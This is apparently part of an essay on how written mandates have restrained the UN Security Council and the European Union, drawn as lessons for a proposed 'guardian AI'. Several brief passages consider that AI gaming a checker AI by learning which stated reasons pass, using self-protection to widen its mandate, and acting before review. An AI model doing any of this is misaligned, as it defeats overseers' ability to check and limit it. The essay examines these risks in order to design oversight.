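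The next case began in 1988, when a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Britain and the United States charged two Libyans, and Libya refused to hand them over. In March 1992, acting under Chapter VII, the Council decided in Resolution 748 that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism through concrete actions and to meet the demands made of it was a threat to the peace. The Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country. More than three years had passed since the bombing, and the immediate dispute was about where the two suspects should stand trial.

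Somalia's government had already collapsed when the Council imposed an arms embargo in January 1992. In Resolution 794 that December, the Council found that the "magnitude of the human tragedy" was itself a threat to the peace, and authorised a force led by the United States to protect food deliveries. It again acted under Chapter VII, but no longer relied on refugees or any other cross-border effect. In Haiti, soldiers had overthrown an elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. The Council imposed an oil and arms embargo under Chapter VII in 1993 (Resolution 841) and the next year authorised an invasion to restore Aristide, the first time it had authorised force to reverse a coup.

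The Council called Somalia's situation "unique" and Haiti's "unique and exceptional". Paige observes that it often makes a point of denying that it is setting a precedent. In the American commerce cases, by contrast, judges openly built on earlier rulings. The Council's denials probably made each intervention easier to accept, since a government could vote for it without endorsing the next. But they did little to slow the growth in the Council's use of its powers. Stromseth counts two sanctions regimes before 1990 and at least a dozen between then and 2003.

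### Rules for every state

Until 2001 the Council's binding orders concerned a particular country or conflict. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council adopted Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII. In it, the Council declared any act of international terrorism a threat to the peace, and ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them refuge and tighten border controls. The resolution has no end date. It also does not define terrorism, so each government could apply its own definition.

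Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing. Most states had not yet joined the treaty, but the resolution now bound them to much of it. Hinojosa Martínez points out that the resolution also went further than the treaty, which dealt with money used or set aside for terrorist crimes. The resolution required states to freeze all the funds of the people involved, and even those of "associated persons and entities".

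In April 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, again under Chapter VII. It requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, and to control exports of related materials. Its supporters argued that existing treaties had left a gap and that a new treaty would take too long. The Council has repeatedly extended the term of the committee that monitors the resolution, but states' duties under it have no end date.

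Critics call this legislation, which they say the Charter never authorised. *Interpretation of Article 39 of the UN Charter (Threat to the Peace)* (De la Serna Galván, 2011) distinguishes a law, which is general and applies repeatedly, from a measure aimed at one situation. By that test, the sanctions of the 1990s and the criminal tribunals that the Council set up for Yugoslavia and Rwanda were enforcement measures, while Resolutions 1373 and 1540 were laws. Defenders answer that Article 41 lists its measures only as examples, and that nothing in the Charter requires a threat to be tied to a particular place.

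The text can be read either way. The founders' understanding favours the critics, although not decisively. The founders considered giving law-making power to the General Assembly, where every state has a vote, but rejected the idea. They seem never to have discussed giving it to the Council. It would be odd if they had meant a few states to have a power they had refused to the whole membership.

The strongest part of the defence is that states later consented. By January 2003 all but thirteen of the UN's 191 members had reported to the Council on how they were carrying out Resolution 1373. Before Resolution 1540, India warned about upsetting the balance between the Council and the Assembly, and Indonesia complained that the Council was taking over the role of states, but a majority accepted such rules in urgent and exceptional cases. In *Taking Stock*, Musmeci (2023) finds that later resolutions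 on people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups were welcomed more warmly, and argues that this practice now helps to settle what Article 41 means. However, the evidence comes from statements made in the Council itself, and states that report to a committee backed by sanctions do not necessarily agree that it had the right to ask for the reports.

### Ebola and the limits of a label

In September 2014, Resolution 2177 declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no human enemy was involved. More than 130 states co-sponsored it, an exceptional number, but the Council did not invoke Chapter VII. The resolution urged governments to send help and lift travel bans, and ordered no sanctions. In 2020 the Council called Covid-19 only "likely to endanger" peace. Musmeci finds the difference curious, since Covid-19 had spread across the world.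 The Council can thus use the words "threat to the peace" to attract attention and money without invoking its coercive powers, so counting how often they appear would overstate how far its enforcement has spread.

The Council's debates show a similar pattern. Word embedding places words in a mathematical space so that those used in similar contexts are close together. An embedding of 50,565 policy speeches from open Council meetings between 1990 and 2019 measures how close 5,729 common expressions are to "threat". HIV/AIDS and sexual violence came near it in the 2000s and piracy in the 2010s, while climate change moved closer each decade. But terrorism and weapons of mass destruction were the only specific dangers strongly linked to "threat" in all three decades, and terrorism was the only one that all five permanent members strongly linked to it. These results measure how delegates talk,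 not what they would vote to enforce.

### Does the phrase mean anything?

The Swedish legal scholar Inger Österdahl concluded that the Council "may basically decide or do anything it wishes" and remain within the law. The UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia allowed the Council slightly less freedom in its 1995 *Tadić* ruling, which held that the Council's discretion is not wholly unlimited.

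To test the view that the term is arbitrary, Paige examined 22 episodes, from Franco's Spain in 1946 to chemical weapons in Syria in 2013, and coded the reasons each permanent member gave in debate. China opposed finding a threat in eleven of them, most often because it thought the matter was domestic. American delegates first asked whether the violence was grave enough, then tended to favour action that would defend democracy, human rights or the rule of law. British delegates took a legal approach, applying a rule to the facts. Russia most often objected that the proposed remedy would not work. France was the least predictable and the most willing to agree. Paige concludes that each permanent member has a working definition, and that the Council's own definition lies somewhere between them.

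The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since Paige accepts that the Council as a whole follows no consistent pattern. Some of the members' patterns are also reasons for or against acting, rather than explanations of what a threat is. For example, a danger can exist whether or not sanctions would work against it. Delegates may also give respectable legal reasons for decisions that their governments made out of self-interest. Still, Paige's evidence makes it hard to argue that the members pick their arguments at random. The Council is limited by the overlap between five governments' views, which can shift after an election. In 2025 the new American administration opposed the Council's work on climate and security and often got the words "climate change" removed from its texts, according to the *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent group that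 follows the Council.

### Lockerbie, Kadi and the courts

Libya took the Lockerbie dispute to the International Court of Justice, arguing that a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft entitled it to try the suspects itself. The Council adopted Resolution 748 three days after the hearings on Libya's request for urgent protection ended. The judges then refused the request by eleven votes to five, because members' obligations under the UN Charter override those under any other treaty. In 1998 the Court decided that it could hear the main case, despite British and American objections. It might have had to decide whether a finding under Article 39 can be wrong, but the parties ended the case by agreement in 2003.

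Courts had more success with the Council's blacklist. In 1999 the Council imposed sanctions on the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan. Within three years the sanctions covered a worldwide list of people and groups linked to Osama bin Laden, Al-Qaida or the Taliban. A committee of all fifteen Council members added names that governments proposed, without giving the people listed a hearing. In a paper published alongside Stromseth's, Elin Miller, a lawyer at Sweden's UN mission, described an early case in which Swedish banks indefinitely froze all the assets of three Swedish citizens of Somali origin. In 2002 the UN's own Human Rights Committee expressed concern.

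Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's sanctions list since 2001, sued in the European Union's courts. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation that froze his assets, because nobody had told him the evidence against him or given him a chance to answer it. The court reviewed only the EU's regulation, not the Council's resolution. But the Council relied on states to carry out its sanctions, and the ruling meant that EU members might no longer be able to do so.

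In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. From 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone took effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agreed to keep the name or a member referred the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi from the list in 2012, and the European court ruled in his favour again in 2013.

The reform made the listing process fairer but left the Council's power to list individuals intact. It also covers only the list for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State group. The Council can still remove people for political reasons, as it did with Syria's interim president in November 2025 (summarised in Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*). The judges had leverage because the Council has no police or banks of its own and relies on others to enforce its decisions. A guardian AI that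 enforced its own decisions would not need that cooperation.

### The veto

In December 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution to make climate change a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict. The draft had 113 state sponsors and twelve Council members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. The veto stopped the Council from formally recognising a new kind of threat, but less formal work on the subject continued. In December 2025, eight Council members visited the Lake Chad region as part of an informal group on climate and security.

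The same veto stops the Council from doing the job it was founded for. On 11 March 2026 it condemned Iranian strikes on Gulf states and Jordan and found them a serious threat to international peace. Less than four weeks later, Russia and China vetoed a draft on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had effectively blocked. AFP's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that eleven members voted for the draft and that its sponsors had already removed the authorisation to use force that Gulf states wanted. Russia's ambassador said the text would set a "dangerous precedent", according to Interfax's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Attacks by one state on others, and on a major shipping route, fall well within any reading of Article 39.

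A veto can therefore block new powers, but it doesn't keep the Council to its mandate, because it also protects powers the Council already has. Resolution 1373, for example, has no end date, so repealing it would take another resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The night watchman's consensus rule would protect past growth in the same way. But the Council needed nine votes and no veto each time it widened its powers, whereas a watchman that interpreted its own mandate would need no votes.

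### Expiry dates in 2025 and 2026

The Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991. All fifteen members supported only 61.4 per cent of them, compared with 83.9 per cent between 2014 and 2023. It still took on some unusual tasks. In Resolution 2803 of 17 November 2025, the Council endorsed an American peace plan for Gaza, welcomed a "Board of Peace" as the territory's transitional administration and authorised the board to set up a temporary international force. China and Russia abstained. The Council found that the situation in Gaza threatened regional peace but did not name Chapter VII. That finding was fairly conventional, since war in Gaza had already spread across borders. The larger innovation was to entrust a territory's government to a new body outside the UN, chaired by the American president. Several members worried about the force's terms of reference and the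 small role given to Palestinians.

The authorisation for Gaza runs out at the end of 2027 unless the Council renews it. Supporters of other missions with end dates have had to win a new vote to keep them going, and the Council has used some of these votes to limit or end missions. In Haiti it authorised a force for twelve months to suppress criminal gangs, and in September 2026 extended it for only six. At American insistence it dropped two tasks from its mission in Colombia, and it gave its peacekeepers in Lebanon a final mandate to the end of 2026. Resolution 1373 has no end date, so its opponents would have to win a vote to end it.

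The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran deliberately made the return of sanctions the default. The Council suspended its sanctions, but if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, they would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could no longer protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. China and Russia replied that the three had no standing to do so and that all the sanctions had ended permanently on 18 October, while other members maintain that the sanctions are back in force.

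## How well have written limits restrained the European Union?

The governments that wrote the European Union's treaties worked harder on limits than the founders of the UN Security Council did. The treaties list the Union's powers, exclude some subjects, and bar the Union from doing what its members can do well enough themselves. The Union's own Court of Justice can annul laws that break these rules, but it has seldom done so.

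Under its basic rule, conferral, the Union may act "only within the limits of the competences conferred upon it" by its 27 member states, which keep every other power. In most fields, the European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes a law. The Council, made up of national ministers, and the elected European Parliament must then adopt it. A treaty article must authorise each law.

### Two powers defined by an aim

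Most of these articles cover one subject and set how far the Union may act on it. Article 168 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), for example, lets the Union support public health but forbids it to harmonise national health laws, that is, to replace them with common rules. Articles 114 and 352 grant functional powers, which are defined by an aim instead of a list of subjects.

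Under Article 114 the Union may harmonise national laws to improve the "internal market", in which goods, people, services and money move freely between members. The legal scholar Weatherill points out in *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* that any national rule can qualify if harmonising it would help the market. Article 114 excludes only taxes, the free movement of people and the rights of employees. If one country bans a food additive, producers in countries that allow it cannot sell their usual recipe there, so the health rule is also a trade barrier. The same goes for rules on the environment, consumer protection or animal welfare.

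Article 352 applies when the treaties give the Union an objective but no power to pursue it. The Council may then adopt the necessary measures if every government agrees and the Parliament consents.

Environmental law shows how far this residual power could stretch. The 1957 treaty founding the European Economic Community, the Union's forerunner, gave it no power over the environment. In 1972 the heads of government, meeting in Paris, called for an environmental programme and for the widest possible use of the existing treaty articles, including the residual power. The Council used that power in 1979 to protect wild birds, reasoning that their conservation would help improve living conditions, one of the Community's objectives. The founders probably didn't foresee this use, but every government voted for the law, and in 1987 an amendment ratified by every member gave the Community an express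 power over the environment.

The Court refused a bolder use of the residual power in 1996. The Council had asked whether the Community could join the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty with its own court. In *Opinion 2/94* the judges said that the residual power could not widen the Community's powers beyond the general framework of its treaty. Joining would be a change of "constitutional significance", so it needed an amendment. The member states made that amendment in the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009. That treaty also barred the use of Article 352 to harmonise laws where another article forbids it, but it added no such bar to Article 114.

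### The tobacco advertising case

In July 1998 the Council and Parliament adopted a directive (a law that each member state must write into its own legislation) banning nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. It exempted messages within the tobacco trade, advertising where tobacco is sold, and foreign publications not aimed mainly at the Community market. Until 1987 laws harmonising national rules had required unanimity, so governments had little reason to challenge them. Under majority voting, Germany was outvoted on the tobacco ban, and it challenged the directive in court.

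The sponsors of the ban plainly wanted to protect health, but the treaty excluded any harmonisation of national laws designed to protect and improve human health, so they relied on what is now Article 114 and two related articles about services and business. Weatherill notes that the Commission redrafted the proposal more than once to stress the market and play down health.

In *Germany v Parliament and Council*, usually called *Tobacco Advertising*, the Court of Justice (2000) ruled on a directive restricting tobacco advertising. Germany argued that hardly anyone traded posters or ashtrays across borders and that under 5 per cent of magazines were exported to other member states. It also argued that the directive would abolish the market it was supposed to improve, because it allowed advertising only at the point of sale, which took 2 per cent of the industry's advertising budget. France,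 Finland and the United Kingdom defended the directive. Finland had banned direct tobacco advertising since 1976, yet in one month of 1996 sports programmes on its three national television channels had included four hours of it.

The judges began with the health exclusion. They held that legislators may not use another article to get round it. A law that properly rests on another article may still affect health, however, and health may even be "a decisive factor" in what the law contains. The case therefore depended on whether the directive really served the market, and for this the Court set out a test:

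- The law must genuinely aim to improve the internal market. Differences between national laws, or an abstract risk to trade, are not enough.
- If the aim is to prevent future obstacles to trade, those obstacles must be likely and the law must be designed to prevent them.
- If the aim is to remove distortions of competition, the distortions must be appreciable.

The Court said that without the last condition, the legislature's powers would be "practically unlimited". Chief Justice Rehnquist had raised the same objection to the American government's argument in *Lopez* five years earlier.

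Legislators could lawfully have banned tobacco advertisements in the press. No country was yet stopping foreign newspapers that carried them, but national laws were getting stricter and such barriers were probable. Legislators could also have banned some sponsorship, because sports events were moving to countries that allowed it. But a ban on posters, parasols, ashtrays and cinema advertisements did nothing to help trade in them. The directive also let each country keep stricter rules and did not guarantee that products that complied with it could be sold everywhere. Advertising agencies in permissive countries did have a competitive advantage, but the judges found it remote and indirect.

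The Court annulled the whole directive because saving the valid parts would have meant rewriting the ban, which it regarded as the legislature's job. It had never before annulled a harmonisation law for exceeding the EU's power to regulate the internal market.

### How legislators learned to pass the test

In 2003 the Council and Parliament adopted a narrower ban, covering the press, radio, online services and some sponsorship. Germany sued again, arguing that the law also applied to media with no cross-border market, and lost in 2006. The Court held that legislators need not show a link with trade between member states in every situation a law covers.

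*Vodafone* (2010) concerned a cap on what mobile operators could charge for calls made in other member states. The Court accepted that, without a common cap, governments would probably have adopted different ones. It did not answer the argument that they had little reason to, since a national cap would have hurt a country's own operators while protecting mostly foreign customers. Its evidence was the law's preamble and the Commission's impact assessment, explanatory memorandum and statements at the hearing.

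In *Philip Morris* (2016) and a parallel case brought by Poland, the Court upheld a directive that banned flavoured cigarettes, including menthol, and required health warnings to cover 65 per cent of the front and back of each packet. The Court accepted the directive as a market measure because national rules differed and were likely to diverge further.

Weatherill, writing before *Philip Morris*, argued that the Court's rulings had become a "drafting guide". The Court says that obstacles must be "likely" and distortions "appreciable", so legislators assert both in the preamble, and when somebody sues, the Court reads the preamble and finds the test met. Governments can even create the evidence. The preamble of a 2001 directive on cigarettes recorded that several members would set their own limits on carbon monoxide if the Union did not, and the Court took such statements as proof that laws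 would diverge. A 2009 regulation shut out most seal products, and its official purpose was to free trade in products from traditional Inuit hunts. On this view, the 1998 directive fell because its drafters were careless, and a few sentences about expected national rules on ashtrays might have saved it.

That last claim seems too strong. The 2003 ban left out ashtrays and parasols, and the Council dealt with such advertising in a non-binding recommendation. The judgment therefore changed the law's content as well as its preamble. In 2006 the Court also annulled the Council's approval of an agreement to send airline passengers' data to the American authorities, because the transfer concerned public security rather than the market. But Weatherill treats that ruling as a rare exception, and the later cases mostly support this view. He puts much of the blame on the treaty, because it grants such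 a broad power that judges have little basis for limiting it.

Rights sometimes restrained the EU where the limit on its power to regulate the market had failed. In 2009 the Court upheld, as a market measure, a directive requiring telecoms companies to keep records of their customers' communications for use against crime. In 2014 it struck down the same directive for violating the rights to privacy and data protection. The judges could decide the rights challenge by examining how the directive affected people, without having to decide what it was really for.

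The drafting-guide problem would probably be worse with a guardian AI. In one variant of the night-watchman proposal, a second AI checks that each action falls within the mandate. If it relies mainly on the first AI's stated reasons, the first AI can learn which reasons pass. This might happen without any intent to deceive, because its makers reward it for proposals that win approval. The checker would need its own evidence about the world, which the Court of Justice often lacked or did not seek.

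### The yellow card

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority acts only where lower ones cannot do the job adequately. The Union's members put it in the treaties in 1992, but it has been almost useless as a ground for annulling laws. In a 2002 tobacco case, the Court reasoned that the Union is better placed to remove differences between national laws because no country can do so alone. The same reasoning would justify every harmonisation law. In the menthol case, Poland argued that smokers of menthol cigarettes were concentrated in a few countries, which could deal with the matter themselves. The judges replied that subsidiarity does not limit the Union's powers based on any one member's situation.

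The negotiators of the Lisbon Treaty considered several stronger controls. Weatherill lists a fixed catalogue of powers, the deletion of Articles 114 and 352, a special court for disputes over competence, and a veto for national parliaments. The negotiators rejected all of these, partly because they feared that rigid limits would stop the Union from doing the work its members wanted it to do. They settled on an early warning by national parliaments.

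Each national parliament has two votes, one for each chamber if it has two. After the Commission sends out a proposal, the parliaments have eight weeks to submit a "reasoned opinion" that it breaches subsidiarity. If the objections reach a third of all votes, or a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice, the Commission must review the proposal under what is called the "yellow card" procedure. It may then keep, amend or withdraw the proposal, but must give reasons. If objections to an ordinary law reach a majority of the parliaments' votes, the "orange card" procedure applies. The Commission must then justify keeping its proposal, and either 55 per cent of the Council's members or a majority of votes in the European Parliament can stop it.

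| Proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monti II, on the right to strike (2012) | 19 of 54 | 18 | Withdrawn |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office (2013) | 18 of 56 | 14 | Kept; 20 states went ahead in 2017 |
| Posted workers (2016) | 22 of 56 | 19 | Kept; became law in 2018 |

Monti II followed two rulings in 2007 that had limited strikes against companies operating across borders. The Commission denied that the proposal breached subsidiarity and said it was withdrawing it because it lacked support in the Council and the European Parliament. A single government could have blocked the proposal anyway, because it relied on Article 352. Monti II is therefore weak evidence that the yellow card works, even though it is the card's only apparent success.

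The Commission kept its plan for a European prosecutor to pursue fraud against the Union's budget. The Council could not reach unanimity, so twenty members created the office for themselves under a procedure called enhanced cooperation. Several states whose parliaments had objected stayed out, which protected them better than the yellow card had. The third proposal extended more of the host country's pay rules to workers whose employers send them temporarily to another country. Parliaments in eleven states objected, ten of them in central and eastern Europe, where many of these workers come from. The Commission answered that the matter was cross-border by nature, and the law passed.

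The European Parliament's resolution of 27 November, *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), counted three yellow cards and no orange cards since 2009. Objections had led to two court cases about subsidiarity and proportionality, and the judges found no breach in either. In 2022, national parliaments' objections to a plan to reform European elections were worth eight votes, the most for any proposal since 2017 but less than half the number needed for a yellow card.

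The resolution blames the short deadline, among other things, and proposes twelve weeks. A conference of national parliaments' committees has suggested ten weeks and a threshold of a quarter. The Commission opposes a lower threshold and says it would require a treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. Even a lower threshold would leave the decision with the Commission, which wrote the proposal. The yellow card is also meant for objections that a task belongs at national level, and it largely leaves the more basic complaint that the Union has no power to act at all to the Court.

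### Minimum wages and the word "pay"

Article 153 TFEU lets the Union set minimum requirements for working conditions, but under its fifth paragraph the article "shall not apply to pay", the right of association or the right to strike. In October 2022 the Council and Parliament relied on this article to adopt a directive on adequate minimum wages. Denmark and Sweden voted against it. Neither has a statutory minimum wage, because unions and employers negotiate wages, and both countries wanted to keep legislators out of wage-setting.

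Denmark asked the Court to annul the directive, with Sweden's support. Seven governments joined the case to defend it, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 11 November 2025* (2026). In January 2025 Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, who advised the judges, recommended annulling the whole directive. He thought its subject was obviously pay, since its title included the word "wages".

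On 11 November 2025 the judges annulled only two parts of the directive. The Court of Justice's press release *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive* (2025) explains that the exclusion covers only "direct interference" by EU law in the determination of pay. Examples from earlier cases are a European minimum wage and common rules on the level or components of pay. A law does not interfere directly just because it is linked to pay or affects wages in practice. The Court reasoned that the Union's power over working conditions would otherwise lose its substance.

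The first provision struck down was a list of four factors that countries with a statutory minimum wage had to consider when setting it: its purchasing power, the general level and distribution of wages, wage growth, and productivity. The second barred countries that adjust the minimum wage automatically, for example in line with inflation, from letting the adjustment lower it.

Most of the directive survived. Countries with a statutory minimum wage must still have clear procedures and criteria for setting it, update it regularly and compare it with a reference value such as 60 per cent of the median wage. All members must promote collective bargaining, and those where it covers less than 80 per cent of workers must draw up a plan to raise coverage. Denmark had particularly wanted to remove the bargaining rules. The provisions it did defeat applied only to countries with a statutory minimum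 wage, which Denmark does not have.

In Verfassungsblog's *Case C‑19/23 on the Minimum Wage Directive* (2026), Inês Quadros argues that the Court failed to restrain the legislature. If a law on adequate wages does not directly concern pay, Quadros argues, it is hard to say what law would, other than one that fixes the amount. The Court read the exclusion of pay narrowly because it is an exception to a power of the Union. Quadros objects that under conferral, powers belong to the states unless the treaties transfer them, so the exclusion simply leaves this power with the states. Quadros also doubts that the Union's reach will stop growing here. The judges promised not to give "adequate" a common European meaning, but a later court could decide that national minimum wages now fall within EU law and review them against the Union's charter of rights.

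Lo Faro (2026) replies in *Positive Integration, Not Competence Creep* that the Court merely applied settled case law. EU laws on equal pay, maternity and insolvent employers all affect wages, and nobody had them annulled on that ground. The Advocate General's approach would also give odd results. The Union already guarantees paid holidays in its law on working time, but the same rule would become unlawful if legislators moved it into a law of its own.

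This is a good argument against the Advocate General's reading, but it does not rule out creep. The direct-interference test comes from cases such as *Del Cerro Alonso* (2007), in which a Spanish hospital worker on temporary contracts claimed a seniority allowance that permanent staff received. The claim was about equal treatment, and involved pay only because the unequal treatment concerned money. Hurst observes in *Minimum Wages in Soft Grasp* that the earlier cases had a more remote connection to pay. In 2025 the Court applied the same words to a law about wages themselves, which looks like a precedent ratchet. Lo Faro also concedes that competence creep seems "a structurally inevitable outcome of the integration process", and welcomes its serving workers' rights here instead of free trade.

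Others think the Court was too strict. *The Pay Exclusion, Procedural Competence, and the Limits of Social Constitutionalism* contrasts the ruling with the Court's deference towards the austerity conditions attached to the previous decade's financial rescues, and criticises it for leaving "adequate" without a common meaning. Hurst makes the more practical objection that the direct-interference test gives legislators little guidance for the next directive, since Denmark, the Advocate General and the judges all accepted the test but disagreed about what it meant for this one.

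### Exclusions and general principles

The Court struck two provisions from a law that most governments wanted because the treaties explicitly exclude pay. It has never annulled a harmonisation law for breaching subsidiarity. The difference is understandable, because a judge can compare a list of wage criteria with the word "pay", but whether 27 countries could manage a problem well enough alone is a political judgment. Gil Carlos Rodríguez Iglesias, a former president of the Court, called subsidiarity "a principle of an essentially political nature".

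But an exclusion usually limits only the article that contains it, so the EU can sometimes act under another article instead. The treaty's health article could not support a tobacco ban, but the EU could enact much of one under the market article. Article 153 excludes pay, yet the 2018 law on posted workers regulates their pay under the articles on services. The US Congress did something similar when it could not rely on the commerce power and used taxation instead.

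A guardian AI's task of protecting itself could bring excluded subjects back into its mandate in the same way. To keep out a subject such as water disputes, the drafters would have to exclude it from the whole mandate, including self-protection, and accept that the AI would not respond to some real dangers.

### Did the members agree to it?

The best defence of the Union's growth is that its members voted for much of it. Harmonisation required unanimity until 1987, and measures under Article 352 still do. Governments have rewritten the treaties several times since then, knowing how the Union used its broad powers. In 2001 they named the predecessors of Articles 114 and 352 as possible sources of creep, and then kept both powers in the Lisbon Treaty. A principal that sees what its agent is doing, reconsiders the mandate and renews it has given a good deal of consent. The US Congress's commerce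 power has never been renewed so regularly.

The defence works best for environmental law, where unanimous votes led to an amendment. It is weaker where most governments outvoted the rest, because a large majority in the Council can adopt a law but has no authority to enlarge the mandate. Of the 27 governments, only Denmark and Sweden voted against the minimum wage directive, but removing the word "pay" from Article 153 would have required all 27 to agree, and those two would presumably have refused.

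Unanimous voting is also a flawed check, because the ministers who vote may gain by moving a decision from their national parliament to the Council. Weatherill describes national parliaments as the main losers from the Union's growth, and adds that consensus among governments used to shield laws of doubtful legality from review because nobody was left to sue. Some national constitutional courts claim the power to review the Union's acts themselves, and do not accept that a government's vote in the Council settles whether the Union had the power to act.

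## Who decides where a mandate ends?

Someone has to settle disputes about how far a mandate reaches. Otherwise a party that expected to lose a case could stop it by denying that the court had jurisdiction. Lawyers use the German term *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* for a body's power to rule on its own jurisdiction.

The Statute of the International Court of Justice gives the Court the power to settle disputes about its own jurisdiction. *Article 36 of the ICJ Statute* (Tomuschat, 2019) quotes the rule from the article's sixth paragraph: "the matter shall be settled by the decision of the Court". Guatemala challenged this power after Liechtenstein sued it over the property of Friedrich Nottebohm, a German-born businessman who had become a citizen of Liechtenstein. Guatemala's acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction expired a few weeks after the claim arrived, and Guatemala argued that the judges could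 then decide nothing, including whether they had jurisdiction. In the *Nottebohm Case* (International Court of Justice, 1953), the judges held that they could decide whether they had jurisdiction, and that the expiry made no difference to a case already before them.

### A tribunal rules on its own creation

In 1993 the Security Council set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first person it tried, argued that the UN Charter gave the Council no power to create a court. The trial judges refused to consider this. They said their job was precise and narrow and did not include reviewing whether the tribunal had been legally created.

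The appeal judges took the opposite view in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995). They reasoned that a court with no valid origin has no authority over anyone, so an attack on its origin is an attack on its jurisdiction. They held that every court has an inherent power to check its own jurisdiction, even if its founders never mentioned one, and that only express words could take that power away. The Council had chosen to create a tribunal rather than an ordinary subsidiary body, so the tribunal had this power. The judges could therefore examine the Council's decision, but only to decide whether they could hear the case. They ruled that the Council had acted lawfully, because the measures listed in Article 41 of the Charter are only examples.

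One of the five judges, Li Haopei, thought that they should not review the Council's actions. The others had a stake in the outcome, since a ruling for Tadić would have closed their own court. Such a ruling would also have implied that the court had no authority to make it. But Tadić could not take the Council to any other court, so no judge would have heard his argument if these judges had refused to.

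By the three baselines, this was growth by interpretation. The tribunal's statute had no provision on reviewing the Council, and the Council had probably not meant its new court to do so. The UN General Assembly later gave some consent to the tribunal itself by electing its judges, approving its budget and praising its work.

### Ruling first and ruling last

Letting an institution make the first ruling on its own jurisdiction is much less dangerous than letting it make the final one. Commercial arbitrators can usually make only the first. Under the UN's model law on arbitration, they may decide that a dispute falls within their authority, but the losing party then has thirty days to ask an ordinary court to decide the point. Letting the arbitrators rule first keeps a party from stalling the case just by denying their authority.

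The International Court of Justice decides cases and also decides whether it has jurisdiction to hear them. In 1984 it held that it could hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for the Contra rebels. The United States withdrew from the case and said that it reserved its rights. The 1986 judgment, in a passage printed in *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, held that this reservation had no effect because the court's ruling on jurisdiction was "final and binding". But the court could not enforce its judgment, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

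A guardian AI would have to make the first ruling, because somebody must decide within minutes whether a missile launch is an attack, but its ruling would not have to be final. The review panel in the night-watchman proposal could examine the decision the following week. How much that would help depends on what the AI had done in the meantime. A party that loses an arbitration can get money back, but a panel could not restore an army's weapons after the AI had destroyed them. It could only order compensation and forbid the AI from doing the same thing again.

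### Karlsruhe and Luxembourg

Two courts claim final authority to decide what powers the European Union has. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg held in *Foto-Frost* (1987) that it alone may declare a Union act invalid. If national courts could too, the same law might bind people in Lyon but not in Munich.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasons from the principal's side. In its *Maastricht* judgment (1993), it said that the Union has power in Germany only because the German parliament agreed to transfer it. A Union act that goes beyond the transfer therefore has no force there, and German judges may check whether an act does so. In *Honeywell* (2010), the German court narrowed this check. It rejected an employer's complaint that the Court of Justice had invented a general ban on age discrimination, holding that it would intervene only if a breach was manifest and significantly shifted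 the balance of power against the member states. It would also let the Court of Justice rule first and allow it some mistakes.

On 5 May 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court found such a breach for the first time. Since 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, mostly government debt, under a programme that the Court of Justice had approved in 2018. According to the German court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the German government and parliament had violated citizens' rights by failing to challenge the ECB. The court found that the ECB had not shown that the programme's monetary aims justified its effects on savers, house prices and the rest of the economy, as the principle of proportionality requires.

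The German judges also had to set aside the Luxembourg ruling, which conflicted with theirs. According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), the Court of Justice exceeds its own mandate if its reading of the treaties is "not comprehensible". The judges gave the ECB up to three months to justify the programme. If it did not, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part.

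Three days later the Court of Justice restated that only it could rule that a Union institution had broken Union law, as European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records. Neither court backed down, but politicians and central bankers defused the conflict. The ECB released documents explaining its reasoning, and in July 2020 the German parliament declared itself satisfied. In April 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court refused to order anything further. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany that June and dropped them in December, after the German government had affirmed the primacy of Union law and promised to do what it could to avoid a repeat. The government could not promise more because the judges are independent.

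The ruling forced the ECB to explain itself but did little to limit its power, because the purchases never stopped. It also set an awkward example. In October 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, by then dominated by the governing party's appointees, declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. Poland's government was then resisting EU rulings that defended the independence of judges. A principal with the final say over its agent's mandate can use that power to restrain the agent or to escape rules the principal itself agreed to.

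### The Connally reservation

A self-judging clause lets a party decide for itself whether the clause applies. When the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, it excluded disputes about matters essentially within its domestic jurisdiction. Senator Tom Connally had the Senate add the words "as determined by the United States of America". France made a similar reservation soon afterwards.

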